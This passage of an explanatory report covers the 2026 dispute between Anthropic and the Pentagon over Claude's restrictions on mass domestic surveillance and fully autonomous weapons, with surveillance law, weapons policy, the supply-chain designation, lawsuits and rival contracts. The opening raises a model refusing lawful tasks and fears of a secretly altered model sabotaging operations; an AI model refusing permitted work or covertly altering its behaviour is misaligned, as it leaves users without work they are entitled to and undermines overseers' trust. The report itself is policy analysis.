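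The Pentagon could test whether Claude really is more likely than its competitors to refuse military work by giving each model the same few thousand tasks and counting the refusals. An "all lawful uses" clause is a poor substitute for such a test because it binds the company but does not change the model's weights, so the model may still refuse a lawful request. The government implied as much in the California court when it said it feared a secretly altered Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights".

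Suppliers also differ in how much control they keep after delivery. A developer that runs its own filters on a classified network, or has engineers there who can intervene, could interrupt an operation in ways that Anthropic could not. If the Pentagon's main fear were that a supplier would stop its software during a fight, it should have worried more about such developers than about Anthropic.

The military can guard against an unreliable model from any company by testing each version thoroughly, keeping the old version until the new one has proved reliable, and having another supplier's model ready. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argued that Hegseth should have considered measures short of exclusion, including "operational controls". Of these precautions, only the spare model would help a commander whose AI declines a task during an operation, and it would help equally if that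 AI were Gemini or Grok.

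## What would Anthropic's two restrictions forbid that the law allows?

Anthropic's two restrictions would forbid some surveillance and some weapons that US law permits. A Pentagon agency can buy records about Americans that police would need a warrant to demand from a phone company, and few legal rules cover how the agency then uses an AI model on them. No law requires a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can change or waive its own policy on autonomous weapons.

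### The wording of the restrictions

In his statement of February 26, 2026, Amodei refuses to allow "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons", which he describes as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed two weeks later, calls the same two uses "surveillance of Americans en masse" and "lethal autonomous warfare". The two versions differ slightly in scope. A Brazilian student in Chicago is in the country but isn't an American, so the statement's wording seems to protect her and the complaint's doesn't. Amodei also doesn't say in the statement how many people must be watched before surveillance counts as "mass".

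Anthropic's public usage policy forbids far more than the two restrictions do. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. It forbids customers from developing or operating weapons software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". Its ban on tracking people without consent covers even "analysis of previously collected data". That ban also still names battlefield management, so Michael's November complaint was accurate about the public policy.

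Taken literally, Anthropic's public policy would have ruled out much of Claude's work in the Maven Smart System, even if an officer approved every strike. But the Pentagon had negotiated looser terms, and Anthropic insisted on keeping only the two restrictions from them. On February 27, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it supported all lawful national security uses apart from these "two narrow exceptions".

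Anthropic's two restrictions are narrow. Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work, so the Pentagon could use Claude to profile a million people in Germany. It could also use Claude to investigate a single American suspected of spying, since that isn't mass surveillance. Amodei calls the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy". Under his terms, Claude can help pick a target as long as a person decides whether to attack it. According to PPC Land, he told CBS News that his objections did not affect about 98 to 99 percent of uses.

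### What surveillance law restricts

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, so the government normally needs a warrant to search a home or listen to someone's calls inside the country. For decades, though, the courts held that people lose this protection for information they give to a company, such as the numbers they dial. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for phone location records because they reveal so much about a person's life. It ruled that the FBI should have had a warrant when it obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's records.

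In that case the government had compelled the phone companies to hand over the records. The justices did not decide whether an agency needs a warrant to buy similar records, and they said they were not considering collection for national security.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) has the same gap. It generally requires an order from a special court before the government wiretaps or otherwise electronically monitors someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. An agency that buys a file from a data broker isn't intercepting anything. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 stops phone and email companies from handing customer records to the government without legal process, but it doesn't cover most data brokers, which often get location data from phone apps and the advertising industry.

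The executive branch sets more detailed rules. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, and the Pentagon manual that implements it govern how intelligence agencies handle information about "US persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents. An agency must need the information for an authorized mission, such as finding foreign spies. It may not collect information solely to monitor speech, worship or other activities that the First Amendment protects. But the manual counts data that the public can buy as publicly available, so it is among the kinds of information an agency may collect. If a collection includes a great deal of Americans' information, or very sensitive information, a senior official must decide whether it is reasonable, but no judge has to approve it.

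The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency has used commercial location data that includes American phones. In January 2021 it told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it didn't believe it needed a warrant for this. It kept the American records in a separate database and had authorized searches of them five times in two and a half years. These controls are fairly strict, but the agency adopted them itself and could relax them.

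Amodei notes that the intelligence agencies have acknowledged the privacy problem with such purchases and that members of both parties in Congress oppose them. In a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, the ACLU (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that existing law does too little to protect people in the United States when the government applies AI to its huge stores of data.

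### A worked example with a million phones

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency looking for foreign spies near military bases buys a year of location records for a million phones in the United States. (The figures here are invented.) At this stage AI makes no difference, and the purchase is probably lawful because the mission is authorized, the seller is willing, and each phone is listed under an advertising number instead of a name. A senior official has to sign off because the file covers so many Americans.

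The agency then works out where each phone is at night and during the working day. Ordinary software has been able to do this for years. By matching the addresses to property records, which are also for sale, the agency can link most of the phones to names. This is probably lawful too, for the same reasons, although the Pentagon's rules on US persons now clearly apply to the results.

Next, a model combines each person's movements with purchased web-browsing records and public social media posts, and writes a page on the person's job, friends, religion, health and debts. No statute requires a warrant to combine records that an agency already holds lawfully. Someone could argue from *Carpenter* that compiling the profile is a search even if collecting each part was not, but to bring the case they would first have to learn that the profile existed.

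AI makes this step much cheaper. If an analyst needs four hours to write a profile, a million profiles take 4 million hours, or a year's work for about 2,000 people. At $50 an hour, they cost $200 million. If a model can write each one for 10 cents, they cost $100,000, and the agency can afford to do it again next month. Cost used to protect nearly everyone, because no agency would pay analysts to study people it had no reason to suspect. Lawmakers had little need to forbid profiling on a scale no agency could afford. Amodei is referring to this drop in cost when he argues that the law hasn't caught up.

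A model that writes profiles in bulk can also make many errors. If it confuses two people in one of every 100 profiles, it will misdescribe 10,000 people in a million profiles, and probably no analyst will have read most of those descriptions.

Finally, the agency has the model rank everyone and picks 500 people to investigate. It needs a court order to tap their phones, so judges become involved only after the model has analyzed a year of data on a million people. If the agency picked people solely because of where they worship, it would break the Pentagon's own rules.

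Anthropic's restriction would apply once Claude starts writing profiles of everyone in the file. It wouldn't stop the agency from buying the data, matching names with ordinary software, or giving the same job to another company's model.

### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

No treaty or US statute bans autonomous weapons as a class. The laws of war apply to them as they do to other weapons, so an attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians and not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. The more specific rule is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012. Its latest published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

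CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that the directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). The US government has said at international talks on these weapons that this doesn't require manual control. People can exercise judgment earlier, when they decide where, when and how to use the weapon. For example, a commander might send a drone to attack any tank it finds in a certain valley over the next hour, without approving each attack.

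The directive doesn't forbid any particular weapon, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) when the revision came out. It mainly requires testing and review. Three senior officials must approve most lethal autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. One of the three at the first stage is the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Michael now holds. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt from that review, including those that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles while an operator watches. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 version added a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through and a working group to help them, but no major new limits.

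On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and required yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

The revision could matter for models like Claude. People usually apply the directive to the drone or missile itself, while a language model would more likely be part of the software that chooses targets and assigns weapons to them. CSIS argues that this software can select and engage targets, so the Pentagon should treat it as a weapon and put it through the same review. A more cautious article in Just Security argues that the definitions need tightening but not an overhaul, and notes that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The Congressional Research Service's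 *Defense Primer* adds that international talks have no agreed definition either.

### From finding a target to firing

Anthropic's restriction covers a much smaller part of an attack than its name may suggest. The table follows one attack from the first sign of a target, assuming that the targeting software uses Claude.

| Step | What happens | Does Anthropic's restriction apply? |
|---|---|---|
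| Find | Claude searches reports and images for possible targets | No |
| Identify | Claude judges that a building is probably a missile store | No |
| Track | Software follows any movement at the site | No |
| Plan | Claude suggests a weapon and a time, and estimates the risk to civilians | No |
| Decide | Someone or something orders the attack | Yes, if no person makes the decision |
| Fire | The weapon flies to the target and hits it | No, if a person ordered this attack |
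| Assess | Claude compares images from before and after | No |

The Pentagon's directive can allow the attack whether or not an officer approves it, if the weapon passes its reviews and people exercise enough judgment somewhere in the process.

It is harder to tell whether the restriction covers weapons that a human supervises but that can attack without human approval. Suppose Claude announces that it will strike in 30 seconds unless an officer presses a stop button. Under the directive, this is an autonomous weapon that an operator supervises. It isn't clear that it fits Amodei's description of taking humans "out of the loop entirely", because the officer can still prevent the attack. But it does automate both the choice of target and the attack, and the officer may have no time to check anything.

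The Pentagon expects to use systems of this kind. In April 2026 it revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack. In the new text, it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions.

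### Are today's models reliable enough?

Amodei doubts that today's frontier models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also objects that, without proper oversight, these weapons can't be relied on to exercise the judgment that trained troops do every day. A model that recognized tanks perfectly would resolve the first objection, but it might still attack a crew trying to surrender.

Many specialists agree with him about current systems. Dozens of researchers from OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, told the court hearing Anthropic's lawsuit that existing AI cannot "safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. Their statement is expert opinion rather than a test result. It carries some weight because they work for Anthropic's competitors,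 though Google is also an investor in Anthropic.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the 10 identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that six of the officials said their teams had found risks in using the system in real operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring it after deployment. A system with a known risk hasn't necessarily failed, and careful teams may find more risks. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because monitoring is how the military would learn about errors that its tests missed.

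The best evidence against Amodei is that armies are reportedly using such weapons already. A Ukrainian drone developer said in June that 10 drones had lost their communications link, found Russian soldiers using onboard AI and killed some of them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. In July a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. It carried an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna, so Ukrainian commanders concluded that it was guiding itself. The first case relies on the word of someone who builds drones. In the second, it isn't clear whether the drone mistook the civilians for soldiers or hit its operators' intended target.

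Neither case reveals much about Claude. A program that recognizes vehicles or soldiers on a small onboard chip does a narrower job than a large language model in a data center, and one could be ready before the other. CSIS is also inconsistent about how far the technology has come, writing that no one has fielded a drone that can do everything on its own, but later that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". It does make a good argument that the US military shouldn't simply wait, since Russia learns from each use, and should experiment in its own exercises, where it controls the conditions. Anthropic's offer of joint research would have been compatible with such experiments.

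Judging a weapon's error rate requires knowing how often the weapon is used and how well people would do the same job. If a system attacks 1,000 targets a day and misidentifies one in 100, it hits 10 wrong targets every day. Officers approving 1,000 targets a day would also make mistakes, perhaps more. There appears to be no public comparison of Claude's error rate with that of officers. Until there is one, Amodei's caution is reasonable, but he hasn't shown that a human decision on each attack would always be safer.

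### The school strike in Minab

A strike in Iran showed how much harm is possible in attacks that the restriction allows. On February 28, 2026, a missile hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and killed an estimated 120 children. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says the US struck the school by mistake after the military had labeled it a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* also reported early findings that pointed to old targeting data.

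The US military was using Claude through Maven during the campaign, but it isn't publicly known whether Claude handled any information about the school, suggested it as a target or had nothing to do with the strike. By June the Pentagon still hadn't released its investigation.

That month Amodei told Bloomberg that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, which he called "a really terrible thing to happen", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). This is plausible, since Anthropic can't see what users do on classified networks. He also said that the strike had not crossed the company's red lines either way because "a human made that final call, not Claude", as Amnesty International USA quotes him. This fits the wording of the restriction. But if Amodei doesn't know whether the military used Claude, he probably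 can't check how the military made the decision, and must rely on the Pentagon's account.

His answer also shows how little the restriction requires of the human. An officer who approves a target from an outdated record satisfies it, even if nobody checks whether the building is now a school. If Claude did pass on the wrong label, that would be a serious reliability problem in a use that Anthropic permits. If it didn't, Minab is evidence that bad data and hurried checks are dangerous, but not evidence about Claude.

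### Why the wording still mattered

The Pentagon says it doesn't want to do what Anthropic forbids. An official told NOTUS that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Another told Bloomberg, in a report NDTV carried, that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". AP reported that Trump's June memorandum restricts using AI for "unlawful surveillance against the American people". If all this is true, the Pentagon could have accepted both restrictions without changing what it was doing, and no immediate harm would have followed if Anthropic had dropped them.

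The main disagreement over surveillance is whether to ban only "unlawful" surveillance. Anthropic's restriction would prevent the surveillance in the example of the million phones, but a ban on unlawful surveillance wouldn't, because nearly every step is probably lawful.

The official statements about weapons describe the present, but the contract would also have covered future work. The new targeting doctrine warns that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", though it also recognizes "serious moral and legal dilemmas". In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027, as the date for the command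 to begin initial operations. Many of its drones may still need a human to approve each attack, but a department with these plans has an obvious reason to avoid a contract that rules out fully autonomous weapons.

Those plans also gave Anthropic a reason to want more than an assurance. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive without asking Congress or its suppliers, and officials don't always follow its less binding guidelines. In the GAO survey, four of the 10 officials said the requirements for their projects didn't match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told the reporters. The office that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its 10 posts by February.

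The Pentagon reasonably objected that the restrictions themselves are vague. Someone must decide whether 200,000 profiles count as mass surveillance, or whether an officer with a stop button is still in the loop. Under Anthropic's terms, the company could dispute the Pentagon's answer.

Clearer definitions, such as a set number of people or a minimum time for an officer to review a target, could have narrowed this disagreement. Other developers later signed contracts with different wording. Lawmakers have struggled with the same problem. The Senate's defense bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military plans attacks with AI, but NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't specify what that judgment would involve.

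## How did the contract negotiation become a government ban?

In September 2025, according to Anthropic, the Pentagon first demanded that the company allow all lawful uses of Claude. For months afterward, the two sides handled the disagreement as an ordinary contract dispute. In January 2026, Hegseth extended the demand to every company that sells AI to the Pentagon. By early March, Trump had told the whole government to stop using Claude, and Hegseth had formally declared Anthropic a risk to national security.

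### The January memorandum

Most of Hegseth's January 9 memorandum on AI strategy is about speed. He set up seven priority projects, including one to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". He wanted soldiers to have new models within 30 days of their public release. A new board was to meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. The Pentagon issued two companion memoranda that day, and Hegseth promoted the program in a speech on January 12, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

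The passage that affected Anthropic comes near the end, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", where Hegseth called for models "free from usage policy constraints" on lawful military work. He ordered the under secretary for acquisition to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days, a deadline that fell on July 8. In the same paragraph, he banned models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful. He treated a supplier's limits on use as much the same kind of problem as political bias.

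In the memorandum, Hegseth ordered Department of War officials to change their contracts, but he named no company and set no penalty for one that refused the new language. A supplier reading it in January could reasonably have expected to lose the Pentagon's business if it refused, but it had no reason to expect a ban on its dealings with other customers.

### Claude and the capture of Maduro

US forces captured the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro, that same month. The Wall Street Journal and Axios reported that the military had used Claude in the operation, according to Space War.

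Michael later told the California court that an Anthropic executive, whom he didn't name, had raised questions about the use of Claude in a military operation with a company that supplies the Pentagon with software for operations. In his March 2 memorandum, he described this as Anthropic's leadership questioning a use that its existing terms "clearly permitted". Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had never objected, and wrote publicly on February 26 that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations".

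The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California could not tell from the government's records whether the executive was asking about Claude's ability to do the job, the operation's legality or morality, or something else. The court did not name the operation. The D.C. Circuit's case involves a sensitive overseas operation. RedState, relying on press articles that Anthropic itself placed in the record, reports that this was the capture of Maduro. According to RedState, Anthropic "raised concerns" about Claude's use, and defense officials then began to wonder whether they could depend on the model.

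The episode is weak evidence that Anthropic's restrictions hindered the military. Michael said the existing contract allowed what the military did, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no operation the restrictions had obstructed. Officials could still have taken the question as a warning, since a commander might well worry that a supplier that asks about one operation could object to the next. But the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic for weeks afterwards, and the California court found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record from before the talks became public.

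### What each side offered

The Pentagon wanted all lawful uses allowed for itself, its contractors and its subcontractors. Anthropic would not give up the two restrictions, and Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft contract language over this disagreement between December 4 and March 4.

Michael's charge that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" stems from a December 4 meeting where, by his account, the company offered to make exceptions if the military phoned to ask. Anthropic denies having sought such a role. It probably meant the offer as flexibility, but the offer understandably alarmed the Pentagon. Under a fixed rule, a commander at least knows in advance what he can't do, whereas an exception by phone depends on who answers and what they decide.

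On January 15 Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of the restrictions and wrote that Anthropic was "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases".

Anthropic also held that giving up the restrictions would "contradict our deeply held values" and undermine the purpose for which its founders had started the company. This objection was harder to bargain over than Claude's reliability, because a better model would not change the company's values. If reliability had been the only problem, the two sides could have agreed to lift the restrictions once the model passed certain tests.

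The two sides were polite in their emails but less so in public, and the California court's account shows both arguing their case in the press. In a long essay in January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and he discussed the subject with The New York Times on February 12. News reports quoted Hegseth saying that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, both negotiators complained about the "noise", and Amodei objected to public remarks by senior officials. Michael later accused Anthropic in a memorandum of using the talks for public relations.

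### The two threats of February 24

Amodei met Hegseth in Washington on February 24. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended the meeting and gave the fullest account of it, which the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said nothing about the model being unsafe or compromised. According to Anthropic's brief, he said he "would love to work with" the company.

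He then gave Anthropic until Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses (by 5:00 p.m. according to the California court, or 5:01 according to news reports). His memorandum had set a July deadline for the Pentagon's other AI contracts.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what the national defense needs. The Pentagon would then declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

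Anthropic called the two threats paradoxical, and Judge Lin later agreed that they were inconsistent. The Pentagon would have to find that Claude was too dangerous to keep in its systems to carry out the first threat, and that it couldn't do without Claude to carry out the second.

The two threats make much better sense as pressure in a negotiation, since either would have hurt Anthropic and both were meant to get the same contract term. A defender of Hegseth could answer that a product can be both essential and risky, because the more the military depends on a supplier, the more harm that supplier can do by letting it down. This is true, but it doesn't explain the second threat. If Hegseth had believed that Anthropic might secretly sabotage its model, forcing the company to keep supplying it would have been a strange way to protect the troops.

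Amodei refused in public on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's demand.

### The announcements of February 27

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and said it had tried to strong-arm the Pentagon. Agencies such as the Department of War would have six months to phase Claude out, and Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help.

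A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He wrote that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also went well beyond Trump's order by declaring that, effective immediately, nobody who did business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He called the decision final and said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

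Read literally, Hegseth's announcement would have cut Anthropic off from much of American industry. A company that sold boots to the Army could not have used Claude to answer customer emails. Amazon's cloud business and Google each own at least 10 percent of Anthropic, according to Anthropic's court filing. Both also work for the Pentagon, so they would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

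PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance* points out that neither post cited any legal authority, but agencies obeyed anyway. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform that day and ended its government-wide contract with Anthropic. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. Someone at the State Department told colleagues "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", on the president's orders. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed within days.

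Late that evening OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, as Liang (2026), in *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*, records.

### The formal designations of March 3

The Pentagon produced its written reasons only after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael's four-page memorandum, the only detailed explanation in the government's record, is dated March 2. In it he wrote that Anthropic had gone from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an unacceptable threat, and he listed four causes:

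- Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law.
- It asked for an approval role in operations.
- It became "increasingly hostile" in the press while the private talks continued.
- Its leadership questioned the use of Claude during active military operations.

None of the four causes on Michael's list is an act of sabotage or a fault in the software. He argued that Anthropic's conduct made it dangerous to rely on a model that the Pentagon couldn't fully inspect and Anthropic might alter. The first cause is true, because Anthropic did insist on stricter terms. The second rests on his reading of the December meeting. The third is partly a matter of opinion, and the fourth leaves out Amodei's assurance that the company had no objection.

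On March 3 two senior officials, the under secretary for acquisition and the chief information officer, recommended a designation, and Hegseth signed it the same day. He made two designations in all, one under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, a defense procurement law, and the other under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

Under FASCSA, Hegseth found a "significant supply chain risk" and decided that no "less intrusive measures" were reasonably available, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). He also found that an "urgent national security interest" required him to act at once, which let him skip the 30 days FASCSA normally gives a company to respond before a designation. Anthropic complains that he explained the urgency in a single sentence, and that the Pentagon had known about the restrictions for more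 than a year.

The six-month transition makes the urgency harder to understand. If the military could accept the risk for six months, it is not obvious why it couldn't spend the first month hearing Anthropic's side. Keeping Claude doesn't prove that the Pentagon thought it was safe, though, because the US was by then at war with Iran and removing software from working systems has its own dangers.

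### "We are very close here"

Michael was still negotiating two days after he called Anthropic a hostile party in his memorandum. On the morning of March 4, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, thanked him for being fast, and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He seems to have attached new contract language, and said he hoped it would work because he was running out of time.

Later that day Anthropic received Hegseth's notices, dated March 3 and effective immediately. The notices did not give any of the facts behind the decision. The company first saw Michael's memorandum on March 19, after it had sued.

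The government later argued that the ban was not a punishment for Anthropic's public statements, because an official seeking revenge would not have continued the talks. Judge Lin concluded the opposite. She saw two separate efforts inside the government, a private negotiation that was going fairly well and a public campaign to make an example of the company.

Michael was apparently ready to sign a contract with Anthropic, which he had just described as an unacceptable threat. This makes the email evidence against the idea that the Pentagon really feared sabotage, since no contract language could have prevented it. The email does not establish whether Hegseth was punishing Anthropic for its speech or for its refusal to sign.

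Amodei's February 27 memo to his staff also leaked on March 4. According to The Information, which published it, he dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" and complained that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. The government later cited the memo in court as a reason to distrust Anthropic. The memo cannot explain the designation, because Hegseth had signed the designation the day before the leak and the California court found no sign that officials knew of the memo by then.

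On March 5 (the date given by the California court), the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. He also extended the ban to contractors' work for the department.

### What the government announced and what it ordered

The formal documents reached far fewer companies and agencies than the posts of February 27.

| Date | Act | What it covered | Statute cited |
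|---|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump's post | All use of Anthropic's technology by any federal agency | None |
| February 27 | Hegseth's post | All business with Anthropic by any company that works with the military | None |
| March 3 | First designation | Anthropic's products in contracts for the Pentagon's national security systems | Section 3252 |
| March 3 | Second designation | Anthropic's products in the Pentagon and in contractors' work for it | FASCSA |

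Suppose a company makes engine parts for the Air Force and uses Claude only in the office that sells parts to airlines. Hegseth's post would have required the company to stop using Claude, but under either formal designation it could continue, because that office's work has nothing to do with the Pentagon.

Once the case was in court, the Justice Department took the narrower view. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's lawyers accepted in the California court that contractors could use Claude for commercial customers and for other federal agencies. They also said that the section 3252 designation did not stop a contractor from using an ordinary Claude license to write software for a national security system, although the Pentagon could forbid this in some other way.

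These concessions came too late to prevent confusion. Hegseth's post had said that the wider ban applied immediately, and a contractor that guessed wrong about the ban risked losing its military work. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with questions and worries about the government's actions.

### The two lawsuits of March 9

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two statutes. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under FASCSA must bring its challenge in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Anthropic therefore challenged the FASCSA designation there. It went to the federal trial court in San Francisco to challenge the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company.

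In both cases Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. It asked the judges to throw out the designations, which it called retaliation for its public statements and its position in the negotiations. The California judge also had to decide whether two social media posts could lawfully bar Anthropic from doing business with any federal agency and with the military's suppliers.

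## What terms did OpenAI, Google, xAI and other suppliers accept?

OpenAI, Google and xAI all agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. OpenAI and Google say they kept limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. xAI doesn't appear to have announced any limits and hasn't answered reporters' questions about its terms. Only OpenAI has published any of its contract language, and most of the limits in it forbid things that law or Pentagon policy already forbids.

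xAI signed first. On February 23, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, a defense official confirmed that xAI had agreed to put Grok on classified systems under the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Officials insisted that Google and OpenAI would have to accept the same standard. One source said that OpenAI was still "not close to getting a deal". It announced one four days later.

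### What OpenAI signed on February 27

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the company's agreement with the Pentagon on X a few hours after Hegseth's post about Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI's principles included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. The Pentagon "reflects them in law and policy, and we put them into our agreement", he added, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026). He later called the deal "definitely rushed".

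The next day OpenAI published extracts from the contract, whose terms are weaker than the three red lines the company also listed. It would not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

OpenAI's agreement allows the Pentagon to use its models "for all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had refused. It prohibits using them to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Neither US law nor the Pentagon's directive requires a person to approve each attack; the directive requires only "appropriate" human judgment. OpenAI's clause therefore wouldn't forbid a commander from sending a drone that has passed its reviews to hunt tanks in a valley for an hour. Anthropic's restriction would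 forbid this if Claude were choosing the targets.

The clause on other high-stakes decisions has the same condition. The model may take over a decision unless existing rules require a human to approve it.

On surveillance, the February text required the Pentagon to follow the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and other rules that already bound it. It also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, "as consistent with these authorities". An agency that buys a million people's location records and follows the Pentagon's manual is arguably acting within those authorities. It could also argue that records anyone can buy aren't private information. The contract also barred use for domestic law enforcement, except where the law permits it.

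Sources told The Verge, in a report that TechYes reproduces, that the Pentagon had not changed its position in its talks with OpenAI. One said the Pentagon would not give up collecting and analyzing bulk data on Americans. The sources are anonymous, but the February text supports their account.

### The March revision

The agreement drew widespread backlash, mainly over surveillance. Altman approached the Pentagon about changing it, and by March 3 the two sides had agreed on new wording but had not formally signed it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

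Under the new wording, the Pentagon may not intentionally use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon says it understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring "through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This appears to go beyond existing law, because the government can lawfully buy such records. In the example of the million phones, the agency could no longer have an OpenAI model write a profile of each owner.

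Read literally, OpenAI's surveillance ban is broader than Anthropic's because it isn't limited to "mass" surveillance. Anthropic would let Claude help investigate a single American suspected of spying, which OpenAI's wording seems to forbid. But OpenAI's ban begins with "Consistent with applicable laws". If that phrase exempts all lawful surveillance, the ban adds almost nothing to existing law. The ban specifically mentions purchased data, which makes this reading harder to defend, though the Pentagon could still argue for it.

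The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave another gap. An agency searching for foreign spies might collect records on thousands of Americans without targeting any of them. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth in a July letter whether the Pentagon's AI contracts allow such incidental surveillance (Warren, 2026). The Brazilian student in Chicago probably isn't covered either, since she is neither a permanent resident nor a US national. Rosen points out in *Expert Comment* that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sought to ban mass surveillance of foreigners abroad.

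OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service. This exclusion may protect Americans more than the new wording does, because it covers the agencies most likely to want a million profiles. But it would be easy to reverse. Altman wrote that these agencies could gain access through a "follow-on modification" to the contract, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

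The published revision left the weapons clause as it was.

### What if the law or the policy changes?

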